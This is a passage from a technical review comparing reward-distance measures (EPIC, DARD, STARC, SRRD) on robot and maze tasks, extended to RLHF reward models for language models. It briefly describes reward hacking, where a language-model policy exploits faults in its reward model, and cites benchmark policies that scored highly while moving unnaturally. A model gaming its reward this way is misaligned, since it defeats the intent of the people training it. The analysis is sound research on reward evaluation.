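|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.61 ± 0.41 |
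| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 642 / 602 | 12.0 ± 0.20 |
| Feasibility | 0 / 0 | 642 / 601 | 642 / 602 | 12.2 ± 0.11 |
| Regress OOD | 12.3 / 9.63 | 14.4 / 6.20 | 642 / 602 | 11.9 ± 0.13 |
| Regression | 28.4 / 12.7 | 690 / 613 | 642 / 602 | 12.0 ± 0.13 |
| Preferences | 110 / 60.0 | 697 / 650 | 668 / 639 | 10.8 ± 0.13 |

Reacher:

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Raw | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.4 ± 1.13 |
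| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 369 / 88.9 | 78.4 ± 3.22 |
| Feasibility | 0 / 0 | 529 / 221 | 368 / 88.3 | 83.4 ± 0.68 |
| Regress OOD | 30.9 / 130 | 27.3 / 60.8 | 370 / 105 | 80.4 ± 0.86 |
| Regression | 49.7 / 184 | 182 / 175 | 371 / 112 | 82.3 ± 1.30 |
| Preferences | 63.5 / 251 | 165 / 170 | 370 / 136 | 32.8 ± 4.99 |

### What the two controls isolate

The Feasibility reward isolates the effect of impossible transitions. It scores every real transition exactly as the shaped reward does, and policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. Yet its EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.642 in Bouncing Balls and 0.529 in Reacher under random coverage. It differs from the shaped reward only by S'-redistribution, which EPIC does not remove.

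In Bouncing Balls, Feasibility's EPIC distance is almost identical to its raw distance, probably because noise with a mean of zero disappears when EPIC averages over thousands of random transitions. f is then close to zero everywhere, so canonicalisation does not remove the shaping. The regression model's EPIC distance is even higher, at 0.690, so in this case canonicalising was worse than using the raw distance.

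DARD gives Feasibility a distance of zero in both environments. This is a little too favourable, because the last term in DARD's formula can also use impossible transitions. If Feasibility had returned noise for those transitions, the distance would have been above zero, so its test apparently counted them as possible.

Regress OOD was used to test whether EPIC's large distances for the regression model come from the training data or from how EPIC handles neural networks generally. Changing the training data to match EPIC's queries reduced the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and from 0.182 to 0.027 in Reacher, while the returns hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the large distances come from querying the regression model outside its training distribution.

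This remedy is rarely practical, though, because it requires a correct label for every impossible transition. A formula can supply those labels, but a person watching a robot cannot, and demonstrations and preferences over real trajectories don't include impossible transitions.

The control also shows DARD's remaining weakness. In Reacher, DARD gives Regress OOD a smaller distance from the ground truth than it gives the regression model (0.031 against 0.050 under random coverage), although both rewards produce good policies. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the gap to DARD's slightly unrealistic last term.

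### Ranking the regression and preference models

The Reacher result is the main evidence against EPIC as a predictor of return. Under random coverage, the preference model has a smaller EPIC distance to the ground truth than the regression model (0.165 against 0.182), but its policy has a lower return (32.8 against 82.3). DARD ranks the two models correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression model.

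The standard errors on EPIC's two distances are 0.004 and 0.011. If the errors are independent, the difference between the distances is only about 1.5 standard errors, and under expert coverage it is less than one. EPIC therefore failed to distinguish a reward that works from one that fails, but the data do not show that it reliably ranks the worse one higher. DARD's difference is nearly five standard errors under random coverage and more than three under expert coverage.

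In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gets this order right under both coverage distributions, but the size of its distances is misleading. The regression model's distance of 0.690 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, so someone who saw it would reject the model as almost unrelated to the ground truth. Yet policies trained on the regression model did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. Its distance is also almost the same as the preference model's 0.697.

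The raw Pearson distance, which does not remove shaping, places the preference model further away than the regression model in three of the four comparisons and gives them nearly equal distances in the fourth. It probably works here because both networks contain similar shaping, so their other errors determine the order. It would fail if only one model were shaped, as it does for the shaped reward.

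#### How much follows from two pairs

The regression and preference models are the only ones researchers could learn in practice, so each environment has only one realistic pair to rank. Random guessing would rank both pairs correctly one time in four. The controls make the explanation for EPIC's failure convincing, but they do not show how often DARD would rank other learned rewards correctly.

The size of a DARD distance is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In Reacher under random coverage, the two models' distances differ by 0.014, corresponding to correlations of about 0.995 and 0.992 with the transformed ground truth, yet the preference model's return is 60% lower. In Bouncing Balls, the distances differ by 0.082, but the return is only 10% lower.

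A safe cutoff for DARD distance would be hard to set even within Reacher. The regression model has a distance of 0.184 under expert coverage and trains good policies, while the preference model has a lower distance, 0.064, under random coverage and trains bad ones. DARD distances are therefore comparable only within one coverage distribution.

Wulfe and colleagues also ran a larger test with 128 hand-written rewards in Reacher. They drew random weights for the distance penalty, the action penalty and the goal bonus, trained a policy on each reward, and compared the policy's return with the reward's DARD distance. Small distances generally went with high returns. But both depended heavily on the sign of the goal bonus, since a negative bonus teaches the arm to stay away from the target. Much of the association may therefore reflect this one easily detected difference. The rewards were also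 formulas, so the test did not involve the unreliable network outputs that DARD was designed to avoid.

### Return as a yardstick

In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the ground-truth reward had the lowest average return, 9.61, compared with 12.0 for the shaped reward, although the two rewards have the same optimal policies. PPO evidently had not found an optimal policy for the ground truth after 8 million steps, and the shaping made the task easier to learn. Return therefore depends on how easy a reward is to optimise as well as how accurate it is.

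This difference of 2.4 between two equivalent rewards is twice the difference between the regression and preference models. It can change the verdict on a distance. Across all six rewards in Bouncing Balls, the rank correlation between a small DARD distance and a high return is only about 0.25. Leaving out the ground truth raises it to about 0.76. (Both figures are calculated from the published means under random coverage.)

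The shaped reward is a fairer baseline than the ground truth, because the researchers fitted the learned models to it. The regression model's return was not measurably lower than the shaped reward's 12.0, and the preference model's was about 1.2 lower. Both models would appear to improve on a perfect reward if they were compared with the ground truth's 9.61. Shaping did not help in Reacher, where the shaped reward's return was slightly lower than the ground truth's and varied more between seeds.

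Difficulty in optimising policies also explains some of the outliers among the 128 random rewards. Several had a small DARD distance but a low return, typically because a small distance penalty and a large goal bonus gave the arm little guidance. Wulfe and colleagues report that policies do well on such rewards with more training, so in these cases the DARD distance was a better measure of the reward than the return was.

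*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this conflict as a basic difficulty of reward design. A reward that only marks success may express the task exactly but be too sparse to learn from, while one that is easy to optimise may lead the policy away from the task.

The Reacher preference model's low return of 32.8 has the largest standard error in the table, so some seeds did much better than others. If the return was low because PPO optimized a reasonable reward poorly, DARD's correct ranking would be partly luck. Scoring the policies with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did, would help to show whether this happened.

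Any fault in the ground-truth reward also affects both distance and return. In tests on simulated humanoid robots, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found nine policies that earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two raters, both members of the research team, judged all nine unnatural, and a scripted policy earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards. A learned reward could be close to such a benchmark and train policies that score well on it, so distance and return would agree without revealing the fault.

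### When neighbouring transitions earn nearly the same reward

Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD performs poorly in PointMaze, where EPIC had done well. For a reward that depends only on the state, DARD's formula reduces to

γ(R(s') − E[R(S')]),

where S' is a state the agent could have reached from s with a random action. DARD therefore compares the state the agent reached with its immediate alternatives. EPIC compares it with states from the whole dataset.

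Suppose the reward is minus the distance to the goal, in a maze about 1 unit wide, and the agent can move at most 0.01 units per step. The states it can reach in one step then differ in true reward by at most 0.02. A network whose errors vary by 0.01 from state to state would correlate strongly with the true reward across the maze, but within each small neighbourhood its errors would be about as large as the differences DARD measures. Errors that shift a whole neighbourhood by the same amount cancel, so the effect on DARD depends on how smooth the network is.

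In the original maze, a regression model's DARD distance was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while its EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. The researchers then made each time step five times longer so that the rewards of neighbouring transitions differed more. The DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048, and the EPIC distances to 0.006 and 0.025, which supports the researchers' explanation.

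The returns make it less clear that DARD was wrong. In the original maze, policies trained on the regression model scored −8.02, well below the −4.73 of those trained on the ground truth. With the longer time step, the scores were much closer, at −2.59 and −2.10. The DARD distance was therefore larger where the shortfall in return was larger. Gleave and colleagues had reported that the regression model did almost as well as the ground truth in the original maze, but Wulfe and colleagues could not fully reproduce their returns for learned rewards. One learned reward per maze is too little evidence to decide whether DARD was measuring noise or local errors that hindered the policy.

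Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. This limitation affects a common kind of task, since robot simulations often use short time steps and smooth rewards such as distance to a goal.

### Errors in the transition model

If two rewards differ only by scale and shaping, the DARD distance between them is zero however inaccurate the transition model is, because the potentials cancel regardless of which next states the model predicts. If the rewards are not equivalent everywhere, errors in the model can make the distance too large or too small.

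DARD can report a difference between two rewards that agree on every real transition if its transition model predicts impossible transitions on which they disagree. This is the same problem EPIC has. DARD can also miss a real difference if the model never predicts the transitions on which the rewards differ. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because it has seen hardly any. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then look equivalent.

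DARD would still detect the difference if the coverage data included collisions, since it also uses the reward of each transition in that data. But a few collisions among a million ordinary transitions would barely change the correlation unless their rewards were very large.

Learned transition models made little difference in most of the experiments. In Bouncing Balls, for instance, the regression model's distance was 0.028 with the constant-velocity formula and 0.029 with the learned transition model. DARD predicts only one action ahead from each state, so errors do not build up as they would over a long simulated trajectory, and both environments are simple enough to model accurately.

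The exception was Reacher under expert coverage, where the learned transition model reduced the regression model's distance from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference model's from 0.251 to 0.210. The expert keeps the arm close to the target, so a tiny movement can determine whether it earns the goal bonus. The learned transition model tended to predict positions too far from the target, where the bonus clearly did not apply and the reward was easier to estimate. This made both reward models look better than they were, but did not change their ranking. The researchers attribute the error to the transition model's squared-error loss, which hardly penalises errors at very small distances.

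### Later tests of DARD

The survey by Yu and colleagues calls DARD "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC, but later experiments support a weaker claim. On the random environments in *STARC*, the original version of DARD tracked regret barely better than EPIC did. The rewards in those environments were not learned, though, so DARD had no unreliable network outputs to avoid.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether each distance is close to zero, the correct value, for two equivalent rewards when it is computed from a limited sample of transitions. DARD generally came closer to zero than EPIC on a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did little better than a raw Pearson distance.

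They then used the distances to identify agents from their rewards. A classifier compared each reward with labelled examples and assigned it to the agent most common among the nearest ones. The test covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Three came from inverse reinforcement learning, and the fourth was a hand-written reward or a standard score for the task.

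DARD was more accurate than EPIC in 12 of the 28 combinations and less accurate in 16. Among the 21 combinations with learned rewards, it was more accurate in only eight, four of them in the two simplest domains. Many of the differences were a point or two. SRRD, the paper's own distance, was significantly more accurate than DARD in 24 of the 28 combinations.

These results do not contradict the Reacher experiment, because the distances used only rewards recorded for sampled transitions. The classifier therefore did not depend on a network's outputs for impossible transitions. The researchers also did not train policies on the rewards, and recognising which agent a reward came from is a different task from predicting return.

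Researchers continued to use EPIC after DARD appeared. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) lists three papers that used it to evaluate rewards, including the CLIP study, and trains a reward model with EPIC distance as an objective. Using EPIC is easy to defend in the CLIP study because its rewards depend only on the state. For a network that also takes the next state as an input, a large EPIC distance may reflect impossible transitions more than the policy the reward would produce.

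## Computing cost and sampling error in continuous spaces

In a small grid, a program can compute a reward distance exactly by going through every transition. A simulated robot has infinitely many states, so researchers must estimate the distance from samples. Larger samples give a more precise estimate but take longer to process, and researchers use reward distances partly to save the time that policy training takes.

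### The EPIC estimator

Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC with two batches of samples. The first contains N_V transitions from the coverage distribution. The second contains N_M pairs, each consisting of a random action u and a random state x that serves as the next state. For each transition in the first batch, they average over the whole second batch:

Ĉ(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x).

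The estimate leaves out the third average in EPIC's formula because that average is a constant, and adding a constant does not change the Pearson distance. The last step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two rewards' estimated canonical forms over the N_V transitions.

Combining every transition with every pair takes about N_V × N_M reward queries (a query is one evaluation of the reward function). Two batches of 1,000 require a million queries, and doubling both batches quadruples that number. The formula has two sums, so a direct implementation makes twice as many queries unless it reuses the sums for states that end one transition and begin the next.

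Shaping cancels in this estimate however small the second batch is. Let Φ̄ be the average of a potential Φ over the states in the second batch. Shaping changes the three terms of the formula by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s')
- −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)

The sum is (γ² − γ)Φ̄, which is the same for every transition. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards is therefore zero, apart from rounding, if both use the same batches. This is why EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 for the equivalent rewards in PointMass.

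Sampling error affects rewards that are not equivalent, but it is usually small. For example, two canonical rewards with a correlation of 0.95 are 0.158 apart. With 4,096 independent transitions and normally distributed rewards, the standard error of that distance is about 0.002. The real error is somewhat larger because neighbouring transitions in a trajectory resemble each other.

### Runtimes in PointMass

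Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five hand-designed rewards in PointMass. They ran EPIC with batches of 32,768 and a quick version with batches of 4,096. They also estimated how long PPO would take to train 15 policies, three for each reward, from the 16 minutes and 23 seconds it took to train one.

| Method | Time | Environment steps | Reward queries | Seeds | Widest 95% interval | Average 95% interval |
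|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick EPIC | 17 s | 8,192 | 17 million | 3 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Full EPIC | 6,738 s | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 30 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| ERC | 1,376 s | 6.55 million | 6.55 million | – | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| NPEC | 29,769 s | 75 million | 75 million | 3 | 0.316 | 0.066 |
| PPO | 14,745 s | 75 million | 75 million | 3 | – | – |

Quick EPIC is about 870 times as fast as PPO. Full EPIC takes nearly two hours, a little under half of PPO's time, and is slower than ERC.

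Full EPIC also makes 14 times as many reward queries as PPO, according to the published counts. The true ratio is probably higher. PPO's 75 million queries correspond to 75 training runs of a million steps each, but the computing time covers only 15 runs, or 15 million queries. EPIC's 1.07 billion is 32,768 squared, so it leaves out the repetition over 30 seeds.

EPIC was still faster because these rewards were simple formulas that took almost no time to evaluate. It also needs far fewer environment steps than PPO and no policy updates. If each query took a millisecond, as it might with a large neural network, the queries would take 12 days for one pass of full EPIC, 4.7 hours for quick EPIC, and 17 minutes for training one policy for a million steps.

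EPIC therefore uses less compute only if the reward model takes little compute to run or the batches are small. With 1,000 samples in each batch, EPIC makes about as many queries as one of these PPO runs. EPIC's queries are also easier to run in parallel because they are all fixed in advance, while PPO has to update the policy before it can collect the next transitions.

The two batches can differ in size. The error in each average over the second batch is about 3% of the reward's standard deviation with 1,000 samples and 0.6% with 32,768. Using 1,000 pairs with 32,768 transitions would reduce the queries from 1.07 billion to 33 million, but make the canonical rewards slightly noisier.

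DARD needs a much smaller second batch. Nyanhongo and colleagues give its computation as proportional to N_V × N_M², because its last term combines the possible successors of s with those of s' for every transition. With both batches at 32,768 samples, that would be about 35 trillion queries. To keep the total at 1.07 billion without shrinking the first batch, the second could contain only 181 samples.

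Environment steps can matter more than queries when the environment includes a real robot or a patient. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that training a policy may be unsafe in healthcare or autonomous driving. A reward distance can be computed from recorded transitions, without letting a half-trained policy act.

#### What the intervals measure

Gleave and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for EPIC and NPEC by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the estimates from different seeds. With three seeds, such an interval cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest estimates, so Quick EPIC's intervals are probably too narrow.

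A narrow interval does not rule out an error common to all the seeds. In PointMass, ERC has narrow intervals but gives some equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56 because the start states vary. More episodes would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### Image rewards that depend on one state

EPIC takes far less computation for rewards that depend only on a single state, because it then needs one query per sampled state and no second batch. With 32,768 samples, this means 32,768 queries per reward instead of about a billion. The reduction is especially useful for image rewards, where each query can involve rendering a picture and running a large network.

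*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* used this shortcut in 2023. Its reward model uses CLIP to score how well an image of a simulated humanoid matches a sentence describing a pose. No formula defines the true reward for a pose such as kneeling, so the researchers used human labels of whether each image showed the pose. EPIC then became a correlation between CLIP's scores and the labels.

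For the kneeling task, the researchers compared four sizes of CLIP model and trained a policy with each. The EPIC distance fell gradually as model size increased, but only the largest model produced a policy that learned to kneel. The distance was therefore lowest for the right model, but it did not show how low it had to be for training to succeed. This is one task with four models from the same family, so it is weak evidence about how well EPIC ranks image rewards in general.

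Yes-or-no labels also make the size of the distance hard to interpret, because a reward model that separates the goal images perfectly can still look far from the reference. Suppose half of the images show the goal, and the model scores all of them higher than the rest. If its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their correlation with the labels is only 0.87, and the distance is 0.26.

### Rare transitions

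In PointMaze, 32,768 samples and 30 seeds were enough to measure the learned rewards precisely. The regression model's distance under random coverage is 0.0358, with a 95% interval from 0.0355 to 0.0361. For all four learned rewards, the 95% interval stays within 1% of the mean under each of the three main coverage distributions.

The interval is much wider for Mirage, the hand-built reward that is too high near one rarely visited state. Under random coverage, its mean distance is 0.0170, with an interval from 0.0035 to 0.0352, so the upper end is about 108% above the mean.

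A few transitions determine the distance. Suppose a random policy reaches the mirage in one of every 100,000 transitions. If the transitions were independent, a sample of 32,768 would miss it 72% of the time, and one of 4,096 would miss it 96% of the time. The distance is close to zero when the sample misses the mirage but can be much larger when the sample includes it, because correlation depends on squared deviations, which give extreme rewards a lot of weight.

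In practice, visits cluster because an agent that enters the area is likely to stay for several steps. One would expect Mirage's wide interval if only a few of the 30 samples contained such a visit.

More samples would have narrowed Mirage's interval without revealing its fault. Even the upper end, 0.0352, is slightly below the distance of 0.0358 for the regression model, which trains good policies. A random policy rarely visits the mirage, so the true distance under this coverage is small. The mixture of expert and random actions visits the mirage more often and gives a distance of 0.397, with an interval from 0.381 to 0.414.

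A wide interval can still be a useful warning. If the distance is not negligible but varies a lot between samples, the tester can look for the few transitions that cause the variation. A narrow interval does not rule out a problem. Under expert coverage, Mirage's interval runs from 0.00002 to 0.00009, almost the same as the interval for the ground truth compared with itself.

### Noise in the STARC estimate

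STARC's VAL canonicalisation needs the value of each state under a fixed policy, which is hard to compute exactly in a continuous environment. *STARC* suggests training a neural network to estimate it. The network learns to match its value for each state to the reward for the next step plus γ times its value for the next state. One can then estimate the norms and the distance from sampled transitions.

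Because the policy is fixed, one set of recorded transitions can work for every reward. But each reward needs its own value network, and the errors in those networks do not cancel.

The paper's test on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, shows the effect clearly. The state has 11 numbers and the action has two. The ground-truth reward penalises large actions and distance from the target. The researchers compared this reward with four others, using VAL with a random policy and L₂ norms for both later steps. A distance of 0 between two rewards means they are equivalent, √2 (about 1.41) means they are unrelated, and 2 means they are opposites.

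| Reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Ground truth with a second, less important target | Small | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random linear function | About 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Negative of the ground truth | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The last column is calculated from the published distances with the formula distance² = 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation computed without subtracting the means. The shaped reward should have a correlation of 1 with the ground truth, but the estimated distance implies only 0.60.

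*STARC* attributes the overestimates to taking absolute values, which makes all noise count as positive. This could explain why the shaped reward's distance is too large, but not why the opposite reward's distance is too small.

Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors. The noise makes each reward larger, so normalising shrinks the part that reflects the true reward. The noise in one reward is also unrelated to the noise in the other, so it adds nothing to their agreement. If the mean square of the noise is v times that of the true canonical reward, and v is the same for both rewards, the expected distance is approximately

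√(2 − 2ρ/(1 + v)).

As v grows, this approaches √2 whatever the true correlation is. The estimated distance is therefore too high for equivalent rewards and too low for opposite rewards, while it stays near 1.41 for unrelated rewards, as in the table. A v of about 0.7 would produce the estimate for the shaped reward, and about 1.2 would produce the estimate for the opposite reward.

#### When the ranking survives

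*STARC* considers the error less serious for ranking because the estimates still put the four rewards in the expected order. This is right if the noise has the same relative size for every reward, since all the correlations then shrink by the same factor.

Unequal noise can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose model A has a true correlation of 0.95 with the ground truth and model B has 0.80, so their true distances are 0.32 and 0.63. If noise reduces A's correlation by 40% and B's by 20%, the estimated correlations become 0.57 and 0.64. B then appears closer to the ground truth, with a distance of 0.85 compared with A's 0.93.

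Differences in shaping could cause this. Shaping changes the value of each state, so the value network has to learn the potential as well. If the potential is large or complicated, the network may make larger errors, even though shaping should not affect the distance.

Noise also narrows the range of estimated distances, which makes similar reward models harder to distinguish. In Reacher, the true distances run from 0 to 2, but the estimates run only from 0.90 to 1.71. The test included an equivalent reward and an exact opposite, so it does not show whether the estimator could rank two decent reward models correctly.

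#### Avoiding the value network

*STARC* points out that the values can come from a different environment, chosen to make them easy to compute, but the final average over next states still has to use the real environment's dynamics.

One convenient choice is an imaginary environment in which every action leads to a random state from EPIC's distribution D_S. The value of s is then the average reward E[R(s, A, S')] plus a constant. EPIC's second batch already estimates this average, so no value network is needed. The shaping cancels exactly, except for a constant that the Pearson distance removes.

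In a deterministic environment such as Reacher, the average over next states has only one term, so this method gives the same canonical form as EPIC for possible transitions and would have given the shaped reward a distance of zero. However, it queries the reward on impossible transitions. Computing a STARC distance for a neural network therefore means accepting either errors in the value estimates or errors in the reward model's outputs for those transitions.

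### Datasets with missing transitions

The EPIC estimator needs the reward for any combination of states and actions. A formula or a neural network can supply it, but a dataset of recorded scores contains rewards only for observed transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity.

Applied to such a dataset, EPIC's formula sums only the known rewards but still divides by N_M, as if every missing reward were zero. Shaping then no longer cancels. For example, if the data contain only a quarter of the transitions out of a state s, the average removes only a quarter of Φ(s).

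Nyanhongo and colleagues show how large the error can be in an example with eight states and one action. They give every transition a true reward of 1 and add shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical reward should always be about 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with a complete dataset, 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The shaping left in the canonical reward was therefore often much larger than the true reward.

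Dividing by the number of recorded transitions would remove all of Φ(s), but the average would also include the potentials of the next states, which would then differ from one starting state to another. EPIC can treat the average next-state potential as a constant only when every state uses the same set of random next states.

#### How SRRD uses the recorded transitions

SRRD, the distance designed for such datasets, takes its next states from the transitions in the data. Its full canonical form is

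C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are successors of s' and s. S₃ covers all the starting states in the dataset, and S₄ covers their successors. S₅ and S₆ are successors of S₁ and S₂. The first three averages remove Φ(s) and Φ(s') but introduce the potentials of S₁ to S₄, which the other four averages cancel.

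Most of these averages follow the order in which states occur in the data, so the dataset probably contains the necessary transitions. The last two are exceptions, because S₆ need not follow S₃ and S₅ need not follow S₄. But some of those transitions should be in the dataset, since S₃ includes the non-terminal successors of s and S₄ includes the successors of s'.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. The bounds on their measure of relative error are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute unshaped reward. For the proof, they assume that the dataset contains nearly all the transitions that follow the usual order.

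These bounds are weaker evidence for SRRD than they appear. The measure divides the leftover shaping by an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward, and that limit grows with the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. The larger divisor is enough to explain why SRRD's bound is half of DARD's, even if both leave the same amount of shaping.

#### Tests on incomplete data

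The experiments give more direct support. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested equivalent rewards, for which every distance should be zero. They varied the amount of data from one to 2,000 runs of a random policy and averaged the results over 200 trials.

When the agent had a 10% chance of jumping to a random state at each step, all three distances improved with more data, and SRRD approached zero fastest. SRRD's advantage was largest without the jumps, when most transitions were impossible and more runs could not produce them. On the 20 × 20 grid, 400 states and four actions then allow at most 1,600 different transitions, or 0.25% of the 640,000 combinations of state, action and next state that EPIC may use.

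Nyanhongo and colleagues also tried an estimator that corrects for the number of recorded transitions and another that uses regression to fill in missing rewards. SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD with both estimators. Regression amounts to training a reward model on the dataset, so it replaces missing values with extrapolated ones, which may be wrong.

SRRD had a lot of shaping to remove in these tests, because the researchers added shaping between one and five times as large as the reward itself. SRRD's lead was generally smaller on rewards from inverse reinforcement learning, to which they added no shaping.

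The study's agent-identification test includes Robomimic, a robotics dataset of human and simulated demonstrations of manipulation tasks. The table gives the percentage of rewards that the raw Pearson distance matched to the right agent, and how many percentage points higher or lower each of the other distances scored. The first row uses rewards for completing the task, and the other rows use rewards learned by three methods of inverse reinforcement learning.

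| Source of the reward | Raw Pearson | EPIC, change | DARD, change | SRRD, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 78.2% | +2.1 | +1.3 | +4.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 82.3% | +4.5 | −2.8 | +7.5 |
| AIRL | 85.9% | +1.2 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
| PTIRL | 80.3% | +3.3 | +2.8 | +3.9 |

SRRD was the most accurate in every row, but the raw distance was at most 7.5 points behind. The raw distance, which does not remove shaping, therefore captured much of the information that identifies an agent. DARD was less accurate than the raw distance on the maximum-entropy rewards, so canonicalising incomplete data can make a comparison worse.

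## Why language-model reward models break the assumptions of these distances

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards for single transitions, such as one movement of a robot arm. The reward models used to train language models give one score to a whole piece of text, and the subsequent training includes a penalty for moving away from a starting model. These differences affect which transitions one can query, what canonicalisation has to remove and whether a distance should ignore scale.

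### One prompt, one response, one score

In RLHF, the policy is a language model that receives a prompt x and writes a response y, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system with three parts: people compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model r(x, y) is usually a language model too. It takes the prompt and the finished response and outputs a single number.

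The policy starts as a copy of a reference model, π₀, which has already learned to follow instructions. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The KL penalty is used because reward models are most reliable near their training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward model, gets worse as the policy drifts away from that data.

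The best policy for this objective has a known formula, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use to work backwards from a trained language model to its reward:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Any response that had some probability originally still has some. EPIC's regret theorem instead concerns a policy that is optimal without any penalty, which can put all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

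### Transitions between texts

Generating a response can be described as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the current text with that token added, so the dynamics are deterministic.

EPIC ignores the dynamics and pairs states at random. A pair might start halfway through an answer about tax law and end, one token later, halfway through a poem, which is a transition no language model could produce. This is a worse problem than it is for robots, because a robot's reward function can at least take two distant positions as input, even if its output is unreliable. A language-model reward model takes only one text, so its output for a jump between two texts is undefined.

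One way around this is to score only the text at the end of the transition. Canonicalisation then just subtracts one overall average, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the raw scores, as it does for the CLIP rewards in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

Another way to apply EPIC is to invent a rule for scoring transitions that cannot occur, but the resulting distance would depend on the rule. Since each token leads to exactly one next state, the rewards for all other next states can take any values without affecting a policy's return. Changing them is a form of S'-redistribution, which EPIC does not remove.

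DARD would avoid most of these jumps, and its transition model would be perfect because it only has to append a token. But DARD would need scores for unfinished responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when training regularly cuts responses off, the truncated texts are out of distribution for the reward model and their scores become unpredictable. The usual solution is to score a response only at its end marker and penalize the policy for writing too much. Nearly all the transitions that DARD compares would then have zero reward.

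Treating the whole response as one action is simpler. The prompt is the state, the policy chooses a response, and the episode ends. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses this one-step description, called a contextual bandit, because single-turn tasks don't need a longer horizon. This description removes the random pairs of texts, but EPIC still draws its random actions independently of the prompt, so it would score each prompt with responses to other prompts, such as a poem in reply to a question about tax.

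### Centring the scores per prompt

Potential shaping becomes much simpler in this setting. Suppose there is no discounting, and a potential Φ assigns a number to every unfinished text and zero to every finished one. Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. Shaping therefore adds the same constant, b(x) = −Φ(x), to the scores of all responses to a prompt, though the constant can differ between prompts.

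Preference data cannot determine b(x). People compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on r(x, y) − r(x, y'), in which b(x) cancels. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as a convenience, since people don't have to give consistent absolute ratings. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that b(x) doesn't affect the penalised optimum either, because adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for that optimum by the same factor.

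Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give very different scores to responses to the same prompt. Correlating their raw scores across many prompts gives a result that depends partly on the arbitrary constant each model adds for each prompt. ERC, the correlation of whole-episode returns, has the same problem, because the score of a finished response is the return of an episode and the prompts are the varying start states. Gleave and colleagues showed that shaping can push the ERC distance towards 0 or 1 when there are at least two start states.

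The natural canonicalisation is to subtract each prompt's average score:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

where Y is a random response to x from the reference model. Both terms contain b(x), so it cancels. The distance is then the Pearson distance between two sets of centred scores.

This is a special case of STARC's canonicalisation, VAL. In the one-step description, nothing follows the response, so the value of a prompt under a fixed policy is the average score of that policy's responses. VAL's formula then reduces to the one above, with the reference model as the fixed policy. A few sampled responses are enough to estimate the value, so VAL does not need the value network that caused large errors in Reacher.

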